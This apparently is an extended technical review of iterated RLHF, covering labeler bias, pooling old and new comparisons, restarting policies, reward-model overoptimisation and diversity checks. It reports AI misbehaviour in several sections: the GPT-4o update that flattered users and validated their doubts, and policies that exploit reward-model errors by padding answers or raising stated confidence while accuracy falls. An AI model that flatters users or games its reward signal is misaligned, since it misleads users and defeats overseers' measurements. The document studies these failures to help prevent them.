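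This supports the prediction about direction within a single round, but it doesn't show what happens when the resulting policy generates the next batch. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from explicit instructions, so they may differ from what a policy produces without them.

Labelers may reward answers that agree with a user's false belief because agreeing seems kind, or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, independent labelers would reduce the bias, but nobody has tested this in their setup. Independent labelers could also still reward agreement because it seems kind.

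Adding more labelers doesn't remove a bias they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress at work could shift many labelers' preferences in the same direction, and that averaging their labels would preserve the shift. They propose an audit but have no data yet.

### Repeated selection by an owner and the public

The people who choose what a model learns from may also want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a loop with two selectors. The model's owner picks from a pool of its outputs, with higher-reward outputs more likely to be picked, and trains the next model on the selection. The public then picks from that model's outputs according to its own rewards, for example by sharing some and ignoring others, and these picks join the data for the next cycle.

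Small differences in reward compound under repeated selection. If the pools are large and both selectors score one response 0.1 higher than another, each selection multiplies the ratio between them by about e^0.1. After 100 selections, a 1:1 ratio has become about 22,000:1. Falahati and colleagues derive three long-run outcomes:

| Owner's and public's favourites | What survives, according to the theorems |
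|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly overlapping | Only the overlap |
| No overlap | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best |

The surviving responses keep their relative proportions from the initial model. If only one favourite is shared, the model ends up producing nothing else. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sets of favourites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep what only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

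The third outcome is harder to accept than the first two. As printed, the update trains the next model on the owner's selection alone, so the public would have no influence, even in choosing among the owner's favourites. If the next model were trained equally on both selections, large pools would favour the response with the highest sum of the two rewards, and it wouldn't matter who chose first. Suppose the owner scores three responses 1, 0.8 and 0, and the public scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. The second response would survive because it has the highest sum, though it is neither side's favourite.

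The paper's experiments are inconclusive. In one, a small GPT-2 model generated text for an owner and a public who preferred different lengths. When their preferred ranges didn't overlap, the output settled at around 4 words. The paper gives the owner's range as 1–3 words in one place and 3–4 in another, so the result may be a compromise or a win for the owner.

The model also assumes that both selectors' rewards never change, that training reproduces the selected outputs exactly, and that generated data eventually far outnumbers the original data. It doesn't include a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, and such a penalty would keep small reward differences from compounding. The results therefore apply best to loops that train each model on the previous model's selected outputs, or that update the reference policy every round.

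### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished the release on April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a GPT‑4o update that combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards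 sycophancy because it can favour agreeable responses.

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to user ratings, in combination with other changes. It did not describe a sampling loop in either account, in which a sycophantic model's responses earned high ratings that then trained a more sycophantic successor. Such a loop is plausible, since ChatGPT's users rate the responses of whichever model is deployed and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But a single training run with a badly weighted reward would also fit the published facts. Outsiders would need to know which model wrote the rated responses and how sycophancy changed from one update to the next to distinguish these explanations.

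The approval process has a clearer lesson for choosing labelers. Before release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and approved the model based on the users' response. The training signal and the trial both measured what users liked in the short term, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a problem with what they liked. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let qualitative concerns block a release.

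### Spending a small number of human labels

Fresh human labels can correct a reward model or AI judge wherever people's judgment is better. For example, the models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favored vague and jargon-filled answers more than people did. An independent AI judge can make some of the same corrections at lower cost if developers have checked it against people on the feature being corrected. Neither people nor AI judges can correct a preference they share with the model, or judge responses that nobody samples.

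With a small budget, it makes sense to have a cheap labeler handle most pairs and people label the comparisons most likely to reveal an error. Random pairs rarely reveal one. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false belief and the policy agrees with it 20% of the time. Only 32% of the pairs for those prompts compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, so 1,000 random labels include about 16 such comparisons. The standard error of labelers' estimated preference for agreement is then about 12 percentage points. Deliberately selecting 200 of these mixed pairs reduces it to about 3 points with a fifth of the labels.

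For prompts like these, developers should give labelers a checked answer and avoid using the person who wrote the prompt as the labeler. Otherwise the labels may measure the bias precisely without correcting it. The same targeting works for other suspected biases, such as a preference for padded responses over plain ones, and for rare kinds of response that developers bring in from the reference policy.

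People can also usefully label pairs on which two AI judges disagree, unless the judges disagree on half of all pairs, as Zhou and colleagues' did. But labeling only these pairs misses every error that both judges make, so people should also label some randomly chosen pairs, including ones on which the judges agree. The rarer the error developers want to detect, the more random pairs they need.

Once people have identified a bias, developers may not need many more human labels to reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate an unwanted feature, and trained reward models to keep preferring the original winner. On average, the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and for vagueness it fell by 22.8 points. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting,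 because the correction went too far. Developers need a second, small set of human labels to detect such overcorrection.

Developers should also use the human labels to correct the reward model before it labels the full batch. Suppose they instead add 30 human comparisons of padded and plain responses to 332 labeled by the reward model, which picks the padded response 73% of the time. Even if people split evenly, the padded response still wins 71% of the combined comparisons. Retraining the reward model on the human comparisons first, with enough weight to change its scores, would let those 30 labels affect all 332 of the model's labels.

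## Combining old and new comparisons and restarting the policy

Before each new round, developers choose which of the old and new labeled comparisons the reward model will train on, and whether the policy will continue from its latest weights or restart from earlier ones. Both choices affect how long an early error lasts.

### Anthropic's test of mixed data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether including newer comparisons helps when the total number stays the same. They had three sets of comparisons. In the base set, most responses came from models that had not yet gone through RLHF. The second set used rejection sampling, in which early reward models picked the best of several responses for crowdworkers to compare. The responses in the online set came from policies that Anthropic updated roughly weekly.

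One 52-billion-parameter policy was trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each set. Both runs used the same settings and trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. They had also preferred the online models in an earlier test, but those models had about 20% more data and better training settings.

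The controlled test shows that replacing two-thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones helped. It doesn't show whether keeping the remaining third helped, because no run used only new comparisons. The runs also used different prompts for reinforcement learning, since each took some of its prompts from its own comparisons.

RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over different responses. To offset this, Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

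The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on all three sets picked the response people preferred in 74% of the base comparisons, 70% of the rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of the online comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to keep from earlier rounds. They studied overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true preference falls. In place of human judgement, they used a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels and measure the results.

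The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating preference training. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model labeled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. Finally, they trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a sampled response more likely if it scores better than expected. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every configuration.

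The first experiment compared three ways to assemble the reward model's training data, with the policy restarted from the reference policy each round. In the fourth round, for example, the reward model was trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 drawn equally from all four batches, or on all 4,000.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). By the fourth round, all three methods kept the score positive even at that divergence. Pooling all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

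Sampling from all the batches did slightly better than using only the latest one. Both methods used 1,000 comparisons, so this gap measures the value of more varied data, though it is uncertain because the latest-only runs had just four seeds. The gap between sampling and pooling was larger and mainly measures the value of more data.

Anthropic found a clear benefit from changing the mix of comparisons while keeping the dataset the same size. However, its base set contained no responses from the newer policies, whereas all three of Wolf and colleagues' datasets included some. Together, the experiments suggest that developers should first include responses from the latest policy in the training data, then add as many older comparisons as they can.

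### Why old comparisons stay useful

A comparison remains valid when the policy changes because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response beats another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes online RLHF as fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Kim and colleagues' analysis of online DPO uses only the newest batch, so their error bound stopped improving at about 0.08 in the earlier example. If the same formula applied to pooled data, combining three late batches would lower the bound to about 0.045.

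Old comparisons also preserve evidence about responses that the policy has stopped giving. In the padded-and-careful example, if the reward model has learned the true rewards, the policy at β = 0.1 gives careful responses practically every time, so the next 1,000 pairs all compare two careful responses. A reward model trained from scratch on only that batch would have no evidence that careful responses beat padded ones. If the policy then restarted from the reference policy, which gives padded responses three times as often as careful ones, training with this reward model could lead it back towards padding.

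Pooling prevents this by keeping the roughly 180 informative comparisons from a first batch of 1,000. Pooling matters less when the policy is more varied, since at β = 0.5 the latest batch alone would contain about 243 comparisons between careful responses and the other kinds.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trained the reward model on older and newer comparisons separately. With only the older ones, the policy's score fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, though the reward model's own performance didn't decline significantly. Training on only the newer ones made the reward model slightly worse, but the policy's scores fell less. The original reward model had labeled the older pairs, so they helped the new reward model retain earlier judgments but added no human evidence.

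In Meta's deployed social-chat system, Nie and colleagues found that adding a batch mainly improved the reward model's accuracy on that batch. Between the September and December 2024 versions, accuracy on all the data collected by late December rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chats and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones. Some of this rise occurred because the later model had trained on more of the batches represented in the test.

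### Combining reward models instead of data

Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine them with the latest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights was not clearly better overall than using only the latest model, and pooling the comparisons did better.

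The padded-and-careful example shows why an old reward model can be less useful than its training data. Suppose the first model scores padded at +1 and careful at −1, a later model correctly scores them at 0 and 2, and both score plain at 0. Averaging the two models' scores gives padded and careful 0.5 each. Taking the lower score for each response corrects padded to 0 but leaves careful at −1, so a method designed to guard against overrating preserves the underrating, which is harder for the loop to correct. Training a reward model on the pooled comparisons could instead balance the few misleading early labels against the later ones.

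This problem may be smaller when the reward models are more accurate. When they had 160 million parameters, averaging their scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. But both methods require every model to score each response during policy training, which averaging the models' weights avoids.

### Restarting, interpolating or continuing

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to start the next policy: restarting from the reference policy, continuing from the latest policy, and interpolating between the latest policy's weights before and after training. The formula for interpolation is

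$$w_{\text{next start}} = (1-\eta)\,w_{\text{last start}} + \eta\,w_{\text{last end}},$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, this is the same as continuing.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarted policies with the same kind of sampled training data improved every round. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most strongly didn't recover.

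Correcting the reward model may not be enough to repair a policy that has stopped producing good responses. Suppose misleading scores at β = 0.1 have produced a policy that gives padded responses 99.99% of the time, and the reward model then learns the true rewards. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, but this policy gives a careful response about once in 1.5 billion samples. Even 1.5 million samples would have a 0.1% chance of including one. The plain and padded responses that PPO samples all score 0, so the rewards don't distinguish between them. A restarted policy gives careful responses 10% of the time, so PPO can reinforce them immediately.

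Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to falling entropy, which fits this explanation. Their KL penalty also did little to prevent the policy from narrowing. With β = 0.0001, moving 200 nats from the starting policy reduced the reward by only 0.02. The restarts therefore did much more than the penalty to limit how far the policy could move.

Continuing from the previous policy can work. Dong and colleagues did so for three rounds of online DPO and improved the policy's benchmark scores. DPO has an advantage here because it can train on a stored comparison even if the policy no longer produces either response. If the dataset includes careful responses that were preferred to padded ones, DPO can make careful responses more likely without the policy having to sample one first.

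Restarts are also common outside RLHF. *SIRI* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, describes methods in which the current model generates a new dataset each round and developers fine-tune the original base model on it, so only the data carries over between rounds.

### Why the gains flattened

Most of Wolf and colleagues' methods improved little after the third round. One likely reason is that each batch adds proportionally less to the pool. The second batch doubles the pool, while the fourth enlarges it by only a third. If every comparison were equally informative, the standard error of the reward estimates would fall by 29% in the second round, 18% in the third and 13% in the fourth.

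The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed, leaving less error to correct. Each restarted policy has the same starting point and trains for the same 6,000 steps, so once the reward model is accurate for the responses the policy produces during training, another round can't change the result much.

Wolf and colleagues relate this to a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, collecting new comparisons and retraining would produce the same reward model. The theory guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's responses. RLHF generally doesn't meet this condition. For example, under the ideal update, raising a response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 1.2 at β = 0.5, but by about 22,000 at β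 = 0.01.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds. Average scores can hide it, since a policy seeks out the highest-scoring responses and the reward model may be wrong mainly about those. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out prompts with both reward models, rescaled each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

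$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)].$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the trained reward model's scores for two randomly chosen responses, and $s$ and $s'$ are gold scores. The function $k$ is 1 for identical numbers and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the MMD is 0.

In every round, the discrepancy fell as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved further from the reference policy. The rise was fastest in the first round.

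The MMD compares the two sets of scores without checking which response got which score. Suppose the gold model scores three responses −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and the trained reward model scores them 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The distributions are identical, so the MMD is 0, even though the reward model ranks the responses in reverse order. In the fourth round, using only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD but lower gold scores than pooling them with earlier ones. Developers who use this measure should also check how often the two models agree on individual pairs.

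### How far the simulation reaches

The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards, and the batches are small too. Wolf and colleagues collected about 1,000 comparisons per round, while *Llama 2*'s 14 batches averaged about 100,000. A reward model trained on so few comparisons benefits more from extra data, so pooling would probably help less in a project as large as *Llama 2*.

The policies also moved unusually far from their starting point. The worst failures in the simulation appeared beyond a KL divergence of 200 nats, whereas Dong and colleagues' estimate from Anthropic's plot corresponds to about 25. The two figures come from different models and response lengths, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, developers who stop training much earlier may benefit less from restarting.

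The simulated labeler is correct by construction, because the same gold model supplies the labels and judges the final policies. Its labels have none of the errors that people make when they get tired, misread a response or change their standards. The experiment therefore can't show how pooling and restarting work with biased labelers. More labels from the same people don't correct a bias they share, and a restarted policy would learn that bias again.

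### Stored comparisons from other models

Stored comparisons can also come from outside the loop. Public datasets contain responses from many models, which may cover kinds of answer that the policy rarely gives. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether mixing comparisons from these datasets with comparisons of the policy's own responses improves DPO.

They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Most of their tests used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, whose stored responses come from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. They also sampled responses from the model they were about to train. The same reward model labeled the stored and newly sampled pairs, and every method trained on the same number of pairs.

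Training Llama on its own responses did better than training it on stored ones by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. These are differences in length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates, so an AI judge decided even the mathematics comparisons. A plausible explanation is that a model learns mathematics best by correcting its own mistakes, while other models' stories and recommendations expose it to options it wouldn't have produced.

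An even mixture worked best overall. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Training data | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 27.9% | 24.8% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| The model's own responses | 27.3% | 25.1% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Half of each | 29.4% | 29.1% | 20.6% | 21.1% |

Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over the two single sources, but that figure matches only the Tulu results. For Llama, the average gain is about 3 points.

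Every row uses the same amount of data, so the gain comes from combining sources. Variety alone doesn't explain the gain, however. Li and Khashabi also made the Llama model's own responses more varied, by raising the sampling temperature or asking for a different answer each time, and the win rates, between 21.4% and 26.9%, were all lower than with its ordinary responses. These varied responses had average reward-model scores between −10.8 and −9.4, compared with −3.4 for the mixture. Keeping only the highest-scoring 40% of the stored pairs and mixing them with an equal number of the model's own pairs improved the results further. Stored comparisons therefore seem to help most when they add good responses that the policy doesn't already give.

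Song and colleagues proposed a different combination, called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to stored comparisons and uses responses sampled from the current policy to keep that policy close to the reference policy. The sampled responses don't need preference labels. In Li and Khashabi's tests, HyPO beat training on stored comparisons alone in three of the four settings and tied in the fourth, but the even mixture beat HyPO in all four.

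Li and Khashabi ran only one round, so their results don't show when the best mixture changes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained models for two rounds. Each round used either stored UltraFeedback pairs or pairs of the current policy's responses. PairRM, an AI preference model, labeled all the pairs. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after the second round.

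| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored, stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been trained extensively, gained most from training on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it trained on stored responses first. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained little from any of this training.

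To separate variety from quality, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of Llama's responses, which were better than the stored responses but less varied. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, against 12.7 for the stored ones. After a first round on stored responses, however, Llama's responses added 8.6 points, while more stored ones added only 3.0. Variety seems to help most at first, when the policy is weak, while quality matters more later. Zephyr's own responses added even more in the second round, at 12.5 points.

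Sun and colleagues propose a simple rule for deciding when to switch. For each prompt, they compare two of the policy's responses with two stored ones, which gives four comparisons. If the stored responses win more than half of these overall, developers should train on stored data, and otherwise on the policy's own. The untrained Llama won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, which fits the first-round results. (The paper's printed formula reverses the score, but its algorithm and conclusions fit this reading.)

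The rule doesn't always work. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, but stored data still improved it more. With a different training method, SLiC-HF, the rule implied that Llama should train on its own responses after a round on stored ones, but doing so cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The rule also depends on the labeler. If PairRM overrated padded answers, for example, the rule would select whichever source contained more of them.

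### Reusing the policy's earlier answers

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested whether a policy's own earlier answers can slow its loss of variety. They trained Mistral-7B on mathematics problems for up to six rounds. In each round, the latest model generated 10 or 50 solutions per problem, and they sorted these into correct and incorrect by checking the final answers. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the correct solutions.

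DIVE changes this process by keeping all the solutions from earlier rounds and selecting a varied set from the pool after removing extreme outliers. The table shows the results with 50 solutions per problem, using each method's best round. The variety score measures how many different word sequences the correct solutions contain.

| Solutions used | GSM8K variety | GSM8K accuracy | MATH variety | MATH accuracy |
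|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.612 | 18.6% |
| All rounds | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.635 | 19.0% |
| Latest round, selected for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% |
| All rounds, selected for variety | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% |

Selecting for variety had a much larger effect than keeping old solutions. With 10 solutions per problem, keeping old ones without selecting for variety lowered the variety score on MATH from 0.647 to 0.636. A larger pool doesn't help much if developers then choose similar solutions from it.

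Another test isolates the value of old solutions more clearly. Qin and colleagues expanded the pool from 10 solutions per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth, either by keeping old solutions or by generating more new ones, and selected for variety in both cases. Keeping old solutions led to more varied output and required generating only 60 solutions per problem in total, instead of 210. Earlier models had produced kinds of solution that later ones rarely gave, so generating more from the latest model was a poor substitute.

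The extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems. With 50 attempts at each problem, the full method found a correct answer for 58.6% of MATH problems, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary method. On GSM8K, the figures were 97.2% and 97.5%. Developers who want varied explanations may still prefer the full method.

DIVE also continues from the latest model and uses it as the new reference policy each round. Updating the reference makes the effects of reward differences compound. Qin and colleagues didn't compare this with restarting the policy, which might have preserved variety without a special selection method.

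### What old data and restarts cost

Pooling old and new comparisons increases the compute needed to train the reward model each round. With equal batches, the fourth round uses four times as much data as the first, and four rounds together require 10 batches' worth of training instead of 4. Over 14 rounds, the total is 105 instead of 14. Sampling a fixed number of old comparisons keeps the amount of training data per round constant, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiment it also lost much of the benefit of pooling.

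Old labels can also reflect outdated instructions. Suppose labelers preferred padded responses to plain ones 73% of the time, but under new guidelines they choose each half the time. After three rounds under the old guidelines and one under the new, each with the same number of these comparisons, a reward model trained on the pooled data would still score padded responses 0.72 above plain ones. After two more rounds under the new guidelines, the gap would be 0.47. Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their guidelines consistent, and they credit this for making their old and new batches compatible.

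If the instructions change, developers can relabel some of the old pairs or remove the affected ones. A mathematics solution that was correct in the first round is still correct in the sixth, so DIVE's reuse of old solutions is safer than reusing old judgments about tone or helpfulness.

Restarting discards the policy's training. In Wolf and colleagues' setup, a continued policy has received 24,000 training steps by the end of the fourth round, while a restarted one has received 6,000. A restarted policy may therefore miss improvements that need longer training, and longer runs would take more compute. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolation could eventually match or overtake restarting, particularly with larger reward models, but they didn't run enough rounds to find out.

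Developers can limit this drawback by saving a snapshot of the policy after every round. If labelers start to dislike the policy's responses while its reward-model score keeps rising, developers can return to the last snapshot that gave good, varied responses. They can keep the comparisons from the failed round and use them to correct the reward model's errors.

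## Checking whether the loop is narrowing

Going back to an earlier snapshot helps only if developers can tell which round went wrong. Several useful checks reuse labels that developers already collect, and the rest need a modest number of extra human comparisons.

### Counting what labelers compare

The easiest check is to count each batch's comparisons by prompt type and kind of response. In the cooking-and-tax example, you would see tax questions fall to 17 in 1,000. A language model can sort the responses, but people should check the rare kinds by hand. Suppose 0.5% of a policy's responses are careful, and the model labels all of those correctly but also labels 1% of the others as careful. About two-thirds of the responses labeled careful are then mislabeled, so the count is about three times the true number.

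Counts also miss kinds of response that nobody thought to list. Reading a random sample of responses from the reference policy can reveal some of these. A sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including a kind that makes up 5% of responses, but only about a 40% chance of including one that makes up 1%.

Developers can also track the share of pairs that contain two near-identical responses. They should measure this from the text rather than from tied labels, because labelers may also call two very different responses equally good. A rising share means that fewer labels compare different kinds of response, but it can also mean that training is working. In the padded-and-careful example at β = 0.5, both responses are of the same kind in 46% of the reference policy's pairs, 66% of the misled policy's pairs and 75% of the pairs from a policy trained on the true rewards. Developers therefore also need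 to check which responses are repeating.

The rate of same-kind pairs is also insensitive to rare kinds of response. It is 50% for a policy that gives two kinds equally often, and 49% for a policy that gives one kind 70% of the time and 30 other kinds 1% of the time each.

### Reward model accuracy on different pairs

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that labelers prefer. Developers can measure it on new pairs from the latest policy (before training on them), on a fixed held-out set, and on pairs from other models. The new pairs show whether the reward model is accurate on the policy's current responses. The fixed set shows whether it now gets comparisons wrong that it used to get right. Pairs from other models can include kinds of responses that the policy no longer produces.

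In the padded-and-careful example, the reward model looked accurate on the latest policy's pairs once its score for padded responses was corrected, even though it still scored careful responses at −1 instead of 2. The next table adds other differences between responses, such as factual mistakes. The reward model scores these differences well enough to agree with labelers on 70% of the pairs that don't compare a careful response with another kind.

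| Source of the test pairs | Careful–other pairs per 1,000 | Accuracy with the error | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 29 | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| Reference policy | 180 | 59.5% | 73.3% |
| Chosen to compare careful with another kind | 1,000 | 12% | 88% |

The error lowers accuracy on the latest policy's pairs by about 2 points. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so developers could easily miss the drop.

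A reward model's limited capacity can make this worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) illustrate the problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a tiny reward model and a policy that chooses points on a plane. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's choices, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward eventually got worse. Retraining it on the same comparisons, with more weight on those the current policy was more likely to produce, made it accurate near the current policy. After this retraining, a model too small to fit the true reward everywhere may make new errors elsewhere, including on responses the policy used to give.

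The same method improved language models without new labels. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, measured with a gold reward model. Reweighting may not explain most of this gain. In a separate single-run test, updating the reference policy while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

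A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models trained on responses from other models became more accurate on validation pairs of the same kind, but training the policy with these reward models didn't improve it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a more general limit on attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set but different reference policies. The correction works cleanly in one case and lowers the true reward in another, but all four have identical test scores. Even knowing the true reward of every test response wouldn't distinguish the cases, because the outcome depends on which responses the trained policy gives.

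In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a penalty on length cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens (the word pieces a model generates) and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which contains open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. After correcting a bias, developers should therefore train a policy on the corrected reward and check that policy's responses, including for features the correction didn't target. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

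### Comparing reward scores with human preference

Developers can also check whether people prefer each new policy as much as the reward model predicts. They give the new and previous policies the same prompts and have people choose between the responses without being told which policy wrote which. Averaging σ(new score − previous score) over the pairs gives the reward model's predicted win rate for the new policy. If the predicted rate is 73% and people choose the new policy 55% of the time, the reward model is overestimating the improvement. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the 55% figure is about 2.5 percentage points.

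In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their models improved considerably during RLHF, but the ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices didn't match the reward models' predictions.

Developers can track the gap between reward and accuracy without human labels when questions have known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that was calibrated on answers from four models, frozen, and then used to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. In each run, 25,600 samples were checked against an answer key, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy. A frozen reward can therefore stay reliable as the policy changes, at least on questions with checkable answers.

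The judge must be independent of the reward model that trained the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* selects the checkpoint with the highest win rate over the previous policy, but it scores wins with the same reward model used in training. This can catch a failed training run, but it can't show that the reward model overrates something. Wolf and colleagues compared score distributions using a gold model, which is only possible in a simulation.

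Like any human labels, these comparisons miss biases that the labelers share and responses that neither policy gives.

### Why token entropy is a poor measure of variety

Developers often monitor token entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over a response. It takes little compute to calculate during training, but it doesn't distinguish different wording from different ideas.

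Suppose a policy always gives the same explanation of why the sky is blue, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms in 20 places. Its responses have 20 bits of entropy. Another policy chooses among 16 equally likely explanations with its first word and always words each one the same way, so its responses have 4 bits. If the responses are equally long, the second policy has a fifth of the entropy per token but gives 16 times as many explanations.

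A model has functional variety if further attempts achieve something new. For problems with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the rest scores 70% on both pass@1 and pass@16, while a model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 50% on pass@1 and nearly 100% on pass@16.

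In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) compared two separately trained Qwen3-8B models on science questions. The model trained with GRPO scored 71.9% on pass@1 and 83.6% on pass@16, while the one trained with self-distillation scored 73.4% and 78.5%. Robert and Qader (2026), in their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, write that the method raised pass@1 and that pass@16 fell, but these figures don't show one model before and after training.

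In this kind of self-distillation, a copy of the model receives correct solutions from the model's own attempts and scores each token of another attempt. The model then learns to match the copy's predictions. The method doesn't compare responses, so the result isn't direct evidence about preference collection, but it does show that average success and variety can move in opposite directions.

The difference in pass@16 is more reliable than the difference in pass@1. Across three training runs, the standard deviations were 1.1 and 0.6 points for pass@16, and 2.0 and 0.8 for pass@1. But the questions were multiple-choice, and with four options, random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%, so some of the GRPO model's advantage could come from less consistent guessing.

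A second task in the same study avoids this problem. Models had to find paths through a graph, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted the kinds of route the models used. Self-distilled models used the fewest kinds and failed on harder graphs that required varied routes.

Token entropy was misleading on both tasks. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO model despite lower pass@16. On the graphs, token entropy didn't distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version rewarded for variety, even though that version used more kinds of route.

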